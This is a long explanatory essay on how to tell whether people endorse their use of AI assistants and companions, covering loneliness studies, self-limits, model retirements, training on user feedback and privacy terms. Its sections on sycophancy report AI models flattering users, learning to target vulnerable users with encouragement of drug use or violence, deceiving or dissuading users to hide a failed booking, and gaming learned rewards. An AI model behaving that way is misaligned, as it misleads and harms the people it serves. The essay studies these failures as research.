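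The donors also disclosed more than other respondents, had lower well-being, and chose which conversations to share. The researchers corrected for who donated using only gender, age, relationship status and how long people had used the app, and relied on statistical assumptions for everything else.

### The same people, several times

Researchers who survey the same people repeatedly can at least see which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all of them. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions.

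On a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated tended to report more social chatbot use four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to report more isolation four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that a technology is more likely to change people's feelings of isolation than to reshape their whole self-image.

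The effect may instead come from imprecise measurement, since a single question measures isolation only roughly. If Irene is lonelier in April than her answer suggests, her heavy use of the assistant that month will partly reflect the loneliness her answer missed. Her use will then seem to predict her loneliness in August, even if it did not cause it. A broader and steadier measure has less of this problem, and the effect disappeared with that measure. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

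Repeated surveys can also reach people who have stopped using an app and no longer appear in the company's logs. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later, by which time 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. People who used the app more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This indirect link was weak, since a person one standard deviation above average in intensity would be expected to score only about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being through less time with others. The researchers also measured all three at the second survey, so using the app may have reduced time with others, or people who already spent little time with others may have used the app more.

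### Two weeks without AI

Random assignment can separate those two possibilities. The Association for Psychological Science describes a trial in which Dunn's team assigned students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student picked at random, or keep a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to a student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, with a browser extension blocking 36 AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. People in the fourteen-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

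The experiment gives some idea of whom people would ask without AI. In written comments, 7.7% of the two-week group mentioned turning to a person for something they would usually have taken to AI, such as asking relatives for a recipe. Another 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives. Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Two weeks without the assistant would give Irene forty more minutes an evening for other people, but she would have no one to listen to her at ten at night.

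All the participants had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people most attached to it are probably missing from the study. The participants also knew what they were giving up and may have expected to feel better. In the two-week group, 86% finished the study, compared with 74% of the one-day group, so those who finished may have differed between the groups.

Researchers need usage records as well as survey answers. Two weeks after the break, people in the two-week group said in a follow-up survey that they were using AI considerably less than the others. But the ChatGPT usage data that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in messages or time. A researcher who had only the survey would have reported that the break changed people's habits.

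### Payments and voluntary limits

Irene planned to talk for twenty minutes and talked for forty. Economists can measure how much of such use a person would rather have avoided. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested the method on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, studying their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Their model says that before the evening, Irene judges x minutes of use by a function u(x). When the evening comes, she chooses as if the function were

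u(x) + γx

where γ measures temptation. Suppose u(x) = 40x − x². Her plan is then 20 minutes, which is worth 400 to her. If γ is 40, she will talk for 40 minutes, which by her earlier standard is worth 0, no better than leaving the app closed. The model also includes habit, in that each period's use adds to a stock that makes later use more attractive.

The researchers separated temptation from habit with two independently randomized treatments. One paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, for three weeks. People used the apps 56 minutes a day less (a 39% fall) while the bonus lasted, 19 minutes less in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The reduction that lasted after the payments stopped is evidence of habit. People will give up some things they enjoy if they are paid enough, so the 56-minute fall is not evidence that the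 use was unwanted.

The other treatment offered no money but let people set a daily limit for each app. Limits took effect the next day, and people mostly could not override them on the spot. 78% of participants set limits that were binding and kept them to the final weeks, which somebody content with her use would have no reason to do. Average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were also willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks of access to the limits. Using the model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate is larger than the 22-minute drop because using an app less today also makes it less attractive tomorrow.

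The 22-minute figure is stronger evidence than the 31% figure, which depends on assumptions such as linear demand. The participants were volunteers, the study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the researchers helped people set limits that matched their own ideals. The researchers expect that the limits would have had less effect without that help.

The method would transfer well to Irene's assistant, with some changes. A hard limit could cut her off halfway through describing a crisis, so the limit should let her finish the conversation and include an emergency override. It should apply only to personal conversations, or it would also stop her from using the assistant for work. Researchers would need to ask whether she had simply moved to another chatbot. One kind of limit may not suit everybody. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang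 and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about chatbot use that people found addictive. The remedies people found helpful differed between the three types it identified: escapist roleplay, attachment to a companion and endless questioning.

A limit also shows only what Irene chose in advance. Allcott and colleagues, like Kleinberg and colleagues, treat the advance choice as the one that counts. Researchers would have to ask her later whether she was glad of the limit.

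### When a company changes the product

Companies sometimes run cruder experiments unintentionally when they change or close a product. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises a case study in which users treated the change as the death of their companion and wrote of grief and betrayal, although the app was still running. When another companion app, Soulmate, closed, some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, while others mourned it as irreplaceable.

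In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours, and the company restored GPT-4o as an option within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Lai studied 1,482 English posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o during nine days of that August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user, who had named a companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Only 31 posts used words such as "forced", but 52% of them invoked users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Posts with such words were no more likely than others to express grief. Some of the anger was therefore about having no say. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which sorts about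 57,000 posts by theme, also finds complaints about notice periods and the pace of retirement alongside accounts of what GPT-4o had meant to people.

This distress is evidence that some people want a particular AI and not just any competent assistant, which a log can't show. Irene's evenings would look the same in either case, and she might not know which was true of her until the assistant changed. People who grieve for GPT-4o while they still have a newer model did not regard the two as interchangeable. The Soulmate users who rebuilt their companion elsewhere seem to have valued the character more than the product.

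But distress doesn't show that the relationship was good for them or that they would endorse it on reflection, since people also suffer when they give up cigarettes. Part of the pain may come from losing something suddenly. Zhao and colleagues' participants, who had agreed to stop and knew when they could start again, ended up less lonely.

The posts are also a poor guide to how common the feeling was. Lai's came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* reports that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people, and it leaves out anyone who missed the model but didn't look for it in a menu.

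A company that is going to retire a model could learn much more from the retirement by withdrawing the model from users in random order over a few months. It could survey users who have lost the model and users who still have it, including the many who never post, and again after half a year. People who still missed the model would have valued what they lost for longer than a habit usually lasts. The second survey could also find people who had come to feel relieved, which protests can't show.

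### Reflection with a prompt

Each of these methods records a judgment that people have already formed. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead built a system that helps a person to work out a standard and then learns it. The procedure has five steps:

1. The person sees a few contrasting examples of an AI agent's behaviour, and explains whether each meets a standard such as respect.
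2. A language model guesses which features she is going by and suggests others she might consider.
3. She explains which of these matter to her. If her definition has changed, she goes back to the examples.
4. The system finds the new case about which it is least certain, and asks her about that one.
5. The language model judges further cases, with the whole dialogue as its guide.

For the fourth step, the uncertainty about a case is 1 − |p(yes) − p(no)|. It is 1 when the model assigns the two answers equal probability and 0 when it assigns all the probability to one. The result is a reward model for one person, expressed in her own words instead of fitted to ratings from thousands of strangers.

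Blair and colleagues tested it on two tasks. In one, 21 people judged whether an agent was respectful towards its neighbours in a simple apple-farming game. In the other, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The researchers compared it with a similar system that collected explanations but left out the reflective dialogue, and with small models trained on 30 of each person's own labelled examples:

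| Task | With reflection | Without reflection | Trained on 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect in the farming game | 68% | 59% | 59% |
| Self-driving car | 65% | 53% | 79% |

The figures measure how accurately each system predicted a person's judgments. Reflection helped in both tasks, although the second result is uncertain because only nine people took part. The dialogues were also short, averaging 16 to 18 minutes. But for the car, where people agreed more with one another, a conventional model with enough examples was more accurate.

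Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the reflective system's influence on people's answers. Several people revised their idea of respect because of its suggestions. They labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so a suggestion that changed someone's mind also changed the answers used to score both systems, and only the reflective system had a record of that suggestion. The accuracy measures how well the dialogue predicted what people would say a few minutes later. To learn whether they had reached a view of their own, researchers could ask for the same judgments after a month and have a second group reflect without suggestions.

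Neither task was about relationships. In a version that was, Irene might be shown five of her own conversations about Marta and asked which she was glad of. If she were then asked whether fairness to Marta mattered as well as honesty, the question might help her express something she had always believed, or it might give her the idea.

### A study of people like Irene

A company could combine several of these methods. Suppose it wants to know whether people who confide in its assistant most evenings would endorse the habit. It invites 200,000 such users, chosen at random, and 20,000 agree to take part (all figures for this study are invented). The participants report how lonely they feel, how long they would like to talk each evening, and whom they would turn to if the assistant were unavailable.

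The company then offers a random half of them an optional time limit. Those who accept choose a number of minutes, which takes effect the next evening, and they can finish a conversation after the time is up. Nobody receives money for setting a limit. After three months, everyone answers the questions again and reports how much time they spent with other people and with other AI systems.

Researchers also interview 400 randomly chosen participants about one conversation each. They choose the conversation at random too, because participants would otherwise pick their best stories. The interviews take place one month and six months after the conversation. The interviewer asks what the person did next, whom they would otherwise have asked and whether they are glad they had the conversation. The interviewer shows them the transcript only after these questions, because people who read it first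 might report what they typed instead of what they remember. Since an interview may make people rethink how they spend their evenings, the main comparison should exclude the interviewees.

To measure the effect of the limit, the researchers should compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't. People who set a limit differ from people who don't, so comparing those two groups would bring back the selection effect. If average use is 8 minutes lower in the group with the offer, and 40% of that group set a limit, then

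effect among people who set a limit = 8 / 0.4 = 20 minutes

provided that the offer changed nothing for the others.

The study has to be so large because of the same dilution. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of d standard deviations between two equal groups, each group needs about 15.7/d² people. Detecting a change in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations, the size Zhao and colleagues found, requires about 1,570 people in each group. If only the 40% who set limits benefit, the average change is 0.04, and each group needs about 9,800.

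| Outcome | Most likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Few people set a limit, and most interviewees are glad of the conversation | Most participants endorse the habit | Whether they noticed and understood the offer |
| Many set a limit and keep it | They did not want some of their use | Whether they moved to another chatbot |
| Many set a limit and soon drop it | What they plan conflicts with what they want at ten | Whether the limit interrupted something important |
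| Use falls, and people see others more and feel less lonely | The assistant was taking the place of company | Whether the change lasts |
| Use falls, and people feel lonelier | The assistant was meeting a need that nothing else met | Whether they had anyone to call |
| People are glad after one month but not after six | Early approval is a poor guide to later judgment | Whether the advice went wrong or their standards changed |

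The interviews would also test whether a thumbs-up reflects considered approval. If people are still glad they had 80% of the conversations they gave a thumbs-up and 78% of the others, the company has little reason to think it does. If the figures are 90% and 50%, the ratings are much more informative than sceptics suppose.

The 180,000 people who declined remain a problem because the company can compare their overall use with the participants', but not how the two groups feel about it. Judging by the donors in Zhang and colleagues' study, people who agree to share their chats seem to confide more than those who refuse.

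Averages could also hide opposite effects. A limit might make people with friends nearby less lonely and people without them lonelier. If the two effects cancelled out, the company would report that limits make no difference. The first survey therefore has to ask people whom they would turn to, before anyone sets a limit. Irene would answer "nobody", so the result that matters for her is the one for people who gave the same answer.

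## Using the evidence to train a model for many people

A company usually trains one model for everybody, using records from people who want different things, rather than a separate model for people who, like Irene, have nobody to call. It can treat users' reactions as a reward, so that training makes whatever earned a thumbs-up more common. Or it can search the records for conversations in which the assistant did badly, judged by a standard that doesn't come from the ratings, and train the next model to do better. Suppose Irene gives a thumbs-up to an unfair verdict on her sister Marta. Using her rating as a reward trains the assistant to give more such verdicts, whereas a company searching for failures might use the same conversation as an example of what to avoid.

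### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model whose later withdrawal led to protests. It finished the release the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

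The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

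The account is clearer about why nobody stopped the release. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The user trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The new reward drew on much the same evidence, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well in the trial whether or not it helps anyone.

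OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when users react well. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter statement, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should catch advice that people come to regret, but not flattering falsehoods that they go on believing.

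### How a slight bias grows

Training can turn a modest preference for agreement into a strong habit, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed mathematically. In the idealised version of the training they analyse, the chance of each answer changes according to

new chance ∝ old chance × exp(β × r)

where r is the answer's score from the preference model and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a user holds a false belief, and every answer that agrees with it scores one point more than every answer that corrects it. About 73% of raters would then pick the agreeing answer. The model's rate of agreement depends on β and on where it started:

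| Training pressure β | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 54% | 3% |
| 2 | 76% | 7% |
| 3 | 90% | 17% |

A model that is already confident of the facts, as in the last column, can shift less toward agreement. Under light training pressure, agreement rises whenever agreeing answers score higher on average. Under heavy pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high scores may be enough to raise agreement, even if agreeing answers don't score higher on average.

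Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from rising. In this example the penalty would be one point. This suits arithmetic mistakes better than family quarrels, where the assistant hears only one side and nobody can check who is right.

### What Meta learned about thumbs

Meta also runs AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive models behind these characters in *CharacterFlywheel* and explain why the team did not use predicted thumbs-up as a direct reward.

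People tend to rate final answers but not clarifying questions, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. People also tend to tap thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern with hearts. Some kinds of conversation attract more positive ratings than others, so a predictor can end up scoring the topic instead of the reply. It can also credit a reply for the good mood that earlier messages created.

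The twelfth version showed what happens when training pushes too hard on a learned score. The preference model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations collected inside the company. When Meta tried the version on the public, people used it 2.9% less. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to get high scores without giving better replies.

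Meta used predicted thumbs ratings only as a minor aid for choosing training examples and based its main reward on trained annotators' comparisons of replies. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several named behaviours over different periods instead of one reaction, so that engineers can see which behaviour the model is exploiting and penalise it.

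Both approaches make a reward harder to game, but they don't make it a better goal. Meta's annotators picked the more engaging reply, and the company judged each model by how many people used it and how much. Seven of the eight models it released to the public did better by that measure than the one before, but that doesn't show whether people like Irene wanted to spend longer evenings with a chatbot.

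### Pleasing a few people or everyone

Users reward different things, so it matters whether a model can tell users apart. Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one scenario, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs again, and rewards encouragement. The models started with ordinary safety training but learned within a few rounds to encourage violence, theft and drug use.

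The researchers then made most of the simulated users reward good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from the descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while behaving well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model.

The remedies were disappointing. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the models' test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy scenario. Using another model to filter out bad examples often worked better, but it backfired in a scenario where a booking fails and the user can't see the error. Instead of learning to claim that the booking had gone through, as it did without the filter, the model learned to talk the user out of the trip.

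Williams and colleagues designed these scenarios so that harmful answers would earn approval, and no real person took part. The experiments therefore can't show how many people would reward such answers. They do show that a small group can be enough for a model to learn to give them, provided something in the conversation identifies its members.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the posters whom readers had blamed that they weren't in the wrong, and named no fault. Each additional 10 percentage points of users seeking this validation in training raised that share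 by 3 to 4 percentage points. Training without any of these users left it unchanged.

The model might have become worse at recognising fault, or it might have become readier to clear people in general. Two measures from signal-detection theory separate these possibilities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of blameless posters whom the model clears, F is the share of blamed posters whom it clears, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means that it clears people more readily. The "half" row below follows from the trends that Zhang and colleagues estimated with one of their two main judging models:

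| Training users who want validation | Blameless posters cleared | Blamed posters cleared | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Half | 79% | 49% | 0.81 | −0.39 |

The model could still tell the groups apart, but it had become more lenient toward everyone. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce this leniency. Among blamed posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, the share it cleared rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points among those who didn't ask.

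When the model could see each user's goal during training, it behaved more like the model in the 2024 experiments. It cleared validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with everyone else. Penalties for clearing people gave different results from one training run to the next. The main experiments used one small model and one kind of simulated user, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial assistants.

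Together the two studies suggest that an assistant's memory affects whom its flattery harms. An assistant that remembers how Irene reacts could learn to flatter her in particular. One that starts each night with no memory of her would be more likely to flatter her sister Marta too, if Marta ever tried it. The relevant share of validation-seekers is their share of the ratings, which could be well above their share of users if they use the assistant heavily. A shift towards flattery isn't inevitable, since a standard preference model barely changed the share of disempowering answers in Sharma and colleagues' test.

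### Finding failures and judging them separately

The best-documented example of the other approach is Anthropic's study of personal guidance. The company sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

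A classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In the relationship conversations it flagged, Claude often agreed that someone else was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, or helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations, roughly 1,100 of 3,400. The figure for spirituality is harder to interpret because people disagree about what it means to be frank when someone asks about a prayer.

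Anthropic found that people pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% elsewhere, and that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. If pushback adds 9 points to the sycophancy rate wherever it occurs, the extra 6 points of pushback would raise the rate for relationship conversations by only about half a point, but that rate was 16 points above the average. Either pushback increases sycophancy much more in conversations about relationships, or most of the difference has another cause, such as Claude hearing only one side of the story.

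Anthropic invented training scenarios based on these patterns of pushback, and a copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's constitution. To test the next models, Anthropic used real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model the first part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, which makes it harder for the model to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too.

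The result is encouraging, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, the design can't show what caused it. To find out, the company could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training includes the invented scenarios. Choosing conversations in which an earlier model failed also favours any newer model, because some of those failures happened by chance and the old model wouldn't repeat them. A fair comparison has to rerun the old model from the same point in each conversation.

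The sycophancy rate also measures only one kind of error. A model can lower it by disagreeing more often, including with people who are right. If Irene has good reason to be hurt by a cancelled visit, an assistant that insists on Marta's side of the story also fails her. Zhang and colleagues' method of scoring blamed and blameless people separately would detect this error, but it relies on readers' verdicts, which are rarely available for private quarrels.

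Anthropic wrote the standard, trained the model and supplied the grader. That protects the standard from users' momentary approval, but not from the company's own blind spots. Outside graders would help, and so would asking users a month later what they thought of the advice they got.

### When most people prefer the worse option

Even perfectly honest ratings can mislead a company when people differ. Suppose a warmer style of answer benefits 70% of users by 1 unit each and costs the other 30% 4 units each, perhaps because they find it intrusive or hard to leave. The average effect is

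0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5

The warmer style does more harm than good. Now suppose the company asks people to choose between the two styles, and everyone picks the one that is better for them. The warm style wins 70% of the comparisons. A standard preference model looks for the gap in scores that predicts this result:

σ(gap) = 0.7, so gap = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The model therefore scores the warmer style 0.85 higher, and training will make the assistant warmer. A choice records which style a person preferred but not by how much. If the minority lost 40 units each instead of 4, the average effect would be −11.3, but the score gap would still be 0.85.

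People may choose less reliably when little is at stake, and then the strength of their preferences does affect the data. If each person follows the same formula with their own gains and losses, 73% of the majority and 2% of the minority will pick the warm style. The error is then much smaller, but the warm style still wins 52% of the time and scores 0.07 higher, even though it is the worse style.

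With more than two options, a preference model ranks each by its average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for the case where something that affects people's choices, such as who they are, is hidden from the model. Suppose the company adds a third style, which is plain unless the user asks for warmth:

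| Style | Effect on 70% | Effect on 30% | Average effect | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 1 | −4 | −0.5 | 70% |
| Warm on request | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |

If a model is warm only when users ask for it, the majority get nearly everything they want and the minority lose almost nothing. The preference model still ranks this style below the warm style, because most people like it slightly less.

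Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average effect from choices alone when such differences are hidden. A company could ask people to rate how much each style helps or bothers them, but one person's 4 may not mean the same as another's, and anyone who wants more influence can exaggerate. A few people with extreme preferences can also have a large effect on an average.

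Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that learns a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a spread s, and the chance that people prefer answer a to answer b is

P(a ≻ b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A wide spread suggests that people disagree about an answer, or judge it by different standards. The 70% result alone could come from a small advantage that people mostly agree on or a large one that they dispute. Comparisons with other answers help to separate these.

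The researchers tried the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They then tested it on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary preference model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A version that learned a range of scores for each answer, and judged the answer by a score near the bottom of that range, did so 13% of the time. It was slightly less accurate about helpfulness, at 66% compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

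Judging answers by their worst scores makes sense when the disagreement is about danger. For matters of taste, it would let a tiny minority veto a style that almost everyone enjoys. In those cases, the range is more useful as a warning that one default won't suit everybody, so the company should find out who objects and why, or offer a choice. OpenAI proposed several default personalities for this reason after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. Such a setting should change the assistant's tone but not its judgment. Irene might reasonably ask for warmth, but that shouldn't change the assistant's verdict on Marta.

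### What people ask for in their own words

People disagree about warmth outside invented examples too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions for an ideal AI that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for the PRISM dataset. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value.

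About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't and 10% had mixed feelings. A preference model trained only on the people with a clear view, 131 in favour and 76 against, would score human-like answers about 0.54 higher. That score would not reflect that some of the 76 found such behaviour "very creepy" or feared that it would replace human relationships. Far fewer people mentioned whether an AI should seek a relationship with its user, with 43 in favour, 15 against and 2 undecided.

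People who agree on a word can also disagree about its meaning. Some people who wanted truthfulness asked for facts backed by expert consensus. Others wanted every side of an argument so they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. An assistant answering a disputed question might have to disappoint one of these groups.

Many people also made their wishes conditional. One wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". The default this person wants is close to the style that lost in the table above, and choosing between a warm answer and a plain one gives them no way to express the condition.

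These answers are better evidence of what people want than of how many want it. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers who wrote about 40 words each, so someone who didn't mention human-likeness may still have cared about it. Two people who sorted the same answers into categories agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that current training methods fail to identify people's real preferences, because models still make things up even though users plainly want accuracy. This argument is less persuasive, because a company can know what people want and still be unable to build it.

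### Learning the value or the style

A company that knew what each person valued would still need its model to apply those values to new situations. This is hard because values and surface features often occur together. Suppose Irene has picked the gentler of two answers ten times, and each time the gentler answer also took Marta's side. Irene may value loyalty or just like a gentle tone.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models attribute a user's choices to the user's values or to a preference for a certain style. The researchers showed each model a series of choices in which an imaginary user always preferred, for example, a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that puts justice first. They then swapped the styles and asked whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that puts justice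 first.

Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Showing them 40 examples instead of 5 made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The rate varied by value, from well below average for keeping promises to 51% for tradition.

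The other 70% are not necessarily mistakes, because the examples fitted both explanations equally well and people do sometimes choose an assistant for its manner. It is also unclear whether humans would do better. In one check, people predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The models also did well when told which values the options expressed, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from the choices. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and learned from examples in a prompt, so newer models, or models trained on such choices, might behave differently.

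The same ambiguity affects preference models, and companies already try to reduce it. Meta discards pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that its preference model won't learn to reward those features. This may not be enough, because when Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the preference model, the average number in the assistant's replies still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The assistant was copying the style of earlier messages.

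A better remedy is to have people choose between an answer that reflects the value and one that has the style, and to ask for their reasons. Irene could compare a blunt answer that defends Marta with a gentle one that blames her. The company would learn more about her loyalty from that choice and a sentence explaining it than from another thousand pairs in which the gentle answer was also the loyal one.

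## Consent, privacy and research ethics

Irene accepted her assistant's terms on the day she opened her account, before she had written anything about her sister Marta. The company has since stored a year of her evening conversations. It could include them in a study, use them to test a new version of the assistant or train the next model on them. Each time it could point to the terms she accepted, though she may not have had any of those uses in mind.

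### What a user may have agreed to

Companies do at least six things with conversations. They store them so that users can return to them, and monitor them for crime, misuse and danger. They may count them in research that produces only totals. Staff or contractors may read some of them. Researchers may publish conversations or quotations from them. A company may also train a model on them, and the model can retain traces of a conversation after the company has deleted the original. Irene might not mind being one of a million people counted in a table, but she might be horrified to learn that a stranger had read what she wrote about her mother.

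OpenAI and Anthropic differ most over training on users' conversations. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out (*How your data is used to improve model performance*, 2026), while Anthropic trains on chats if the user allows it (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*). Most of their other terms are in OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) and Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* and *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

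| Use | OpenAI, in Europe | Anthropic, consumer accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | 30-day retention period, or five years if the user allows training |
| Safety monitoring | Monitors content for fraud, illegal activity and misuse | Designated staff may review chats to enforce the usage policy |
| Aggregate research | Uses de-identified data | Uses Clio, which reports only group patterns |
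| Human reading | Service providers may access data on OpenAI's instructions | Not by default, with exceptions for feedback, enforcement and chats shared for training |
| Publication | May share aggregated or de-identified information with others | Publishes group results that have passed privacy checks |
| Training | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only if the user allows it |

Feedback is an exception to the last row. OpenAI uses content from people who give feedback, even if they have switched training off. Anthropic keeps feedback for five years. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* (2026), a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that allows Anthropic to use reported or safety-flagged chats despite an opt-out. Irene taps thumbs-up on most answers, so she could switch training off and still hand over many of her most personal evening conversations.

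For research and training in Europe, OpenAI relies on "legitimate interests" rather than users' consent. This legal basis lets a company use personal data if its interests outweigh the person's, and gives the person a right to object. Anthropic comes closer to research consent in one respect, because its policy separately describes the data it collects from people who choose to join a study, survey or interview.

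### What people expect

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information should move according to the norms of the setting where a person shared it, an account of privacy she calls contextual integrity. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her symptoms with a specialist but not with her employer. To judge a transfer, we need to know whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it moves. Conversations with AI are hard to judge this way because the setting is new. Irene's evening conversations with AI partly resemble talking with a friend, writing in a diary and using a search engine, and she would expect different privacy norms for each.

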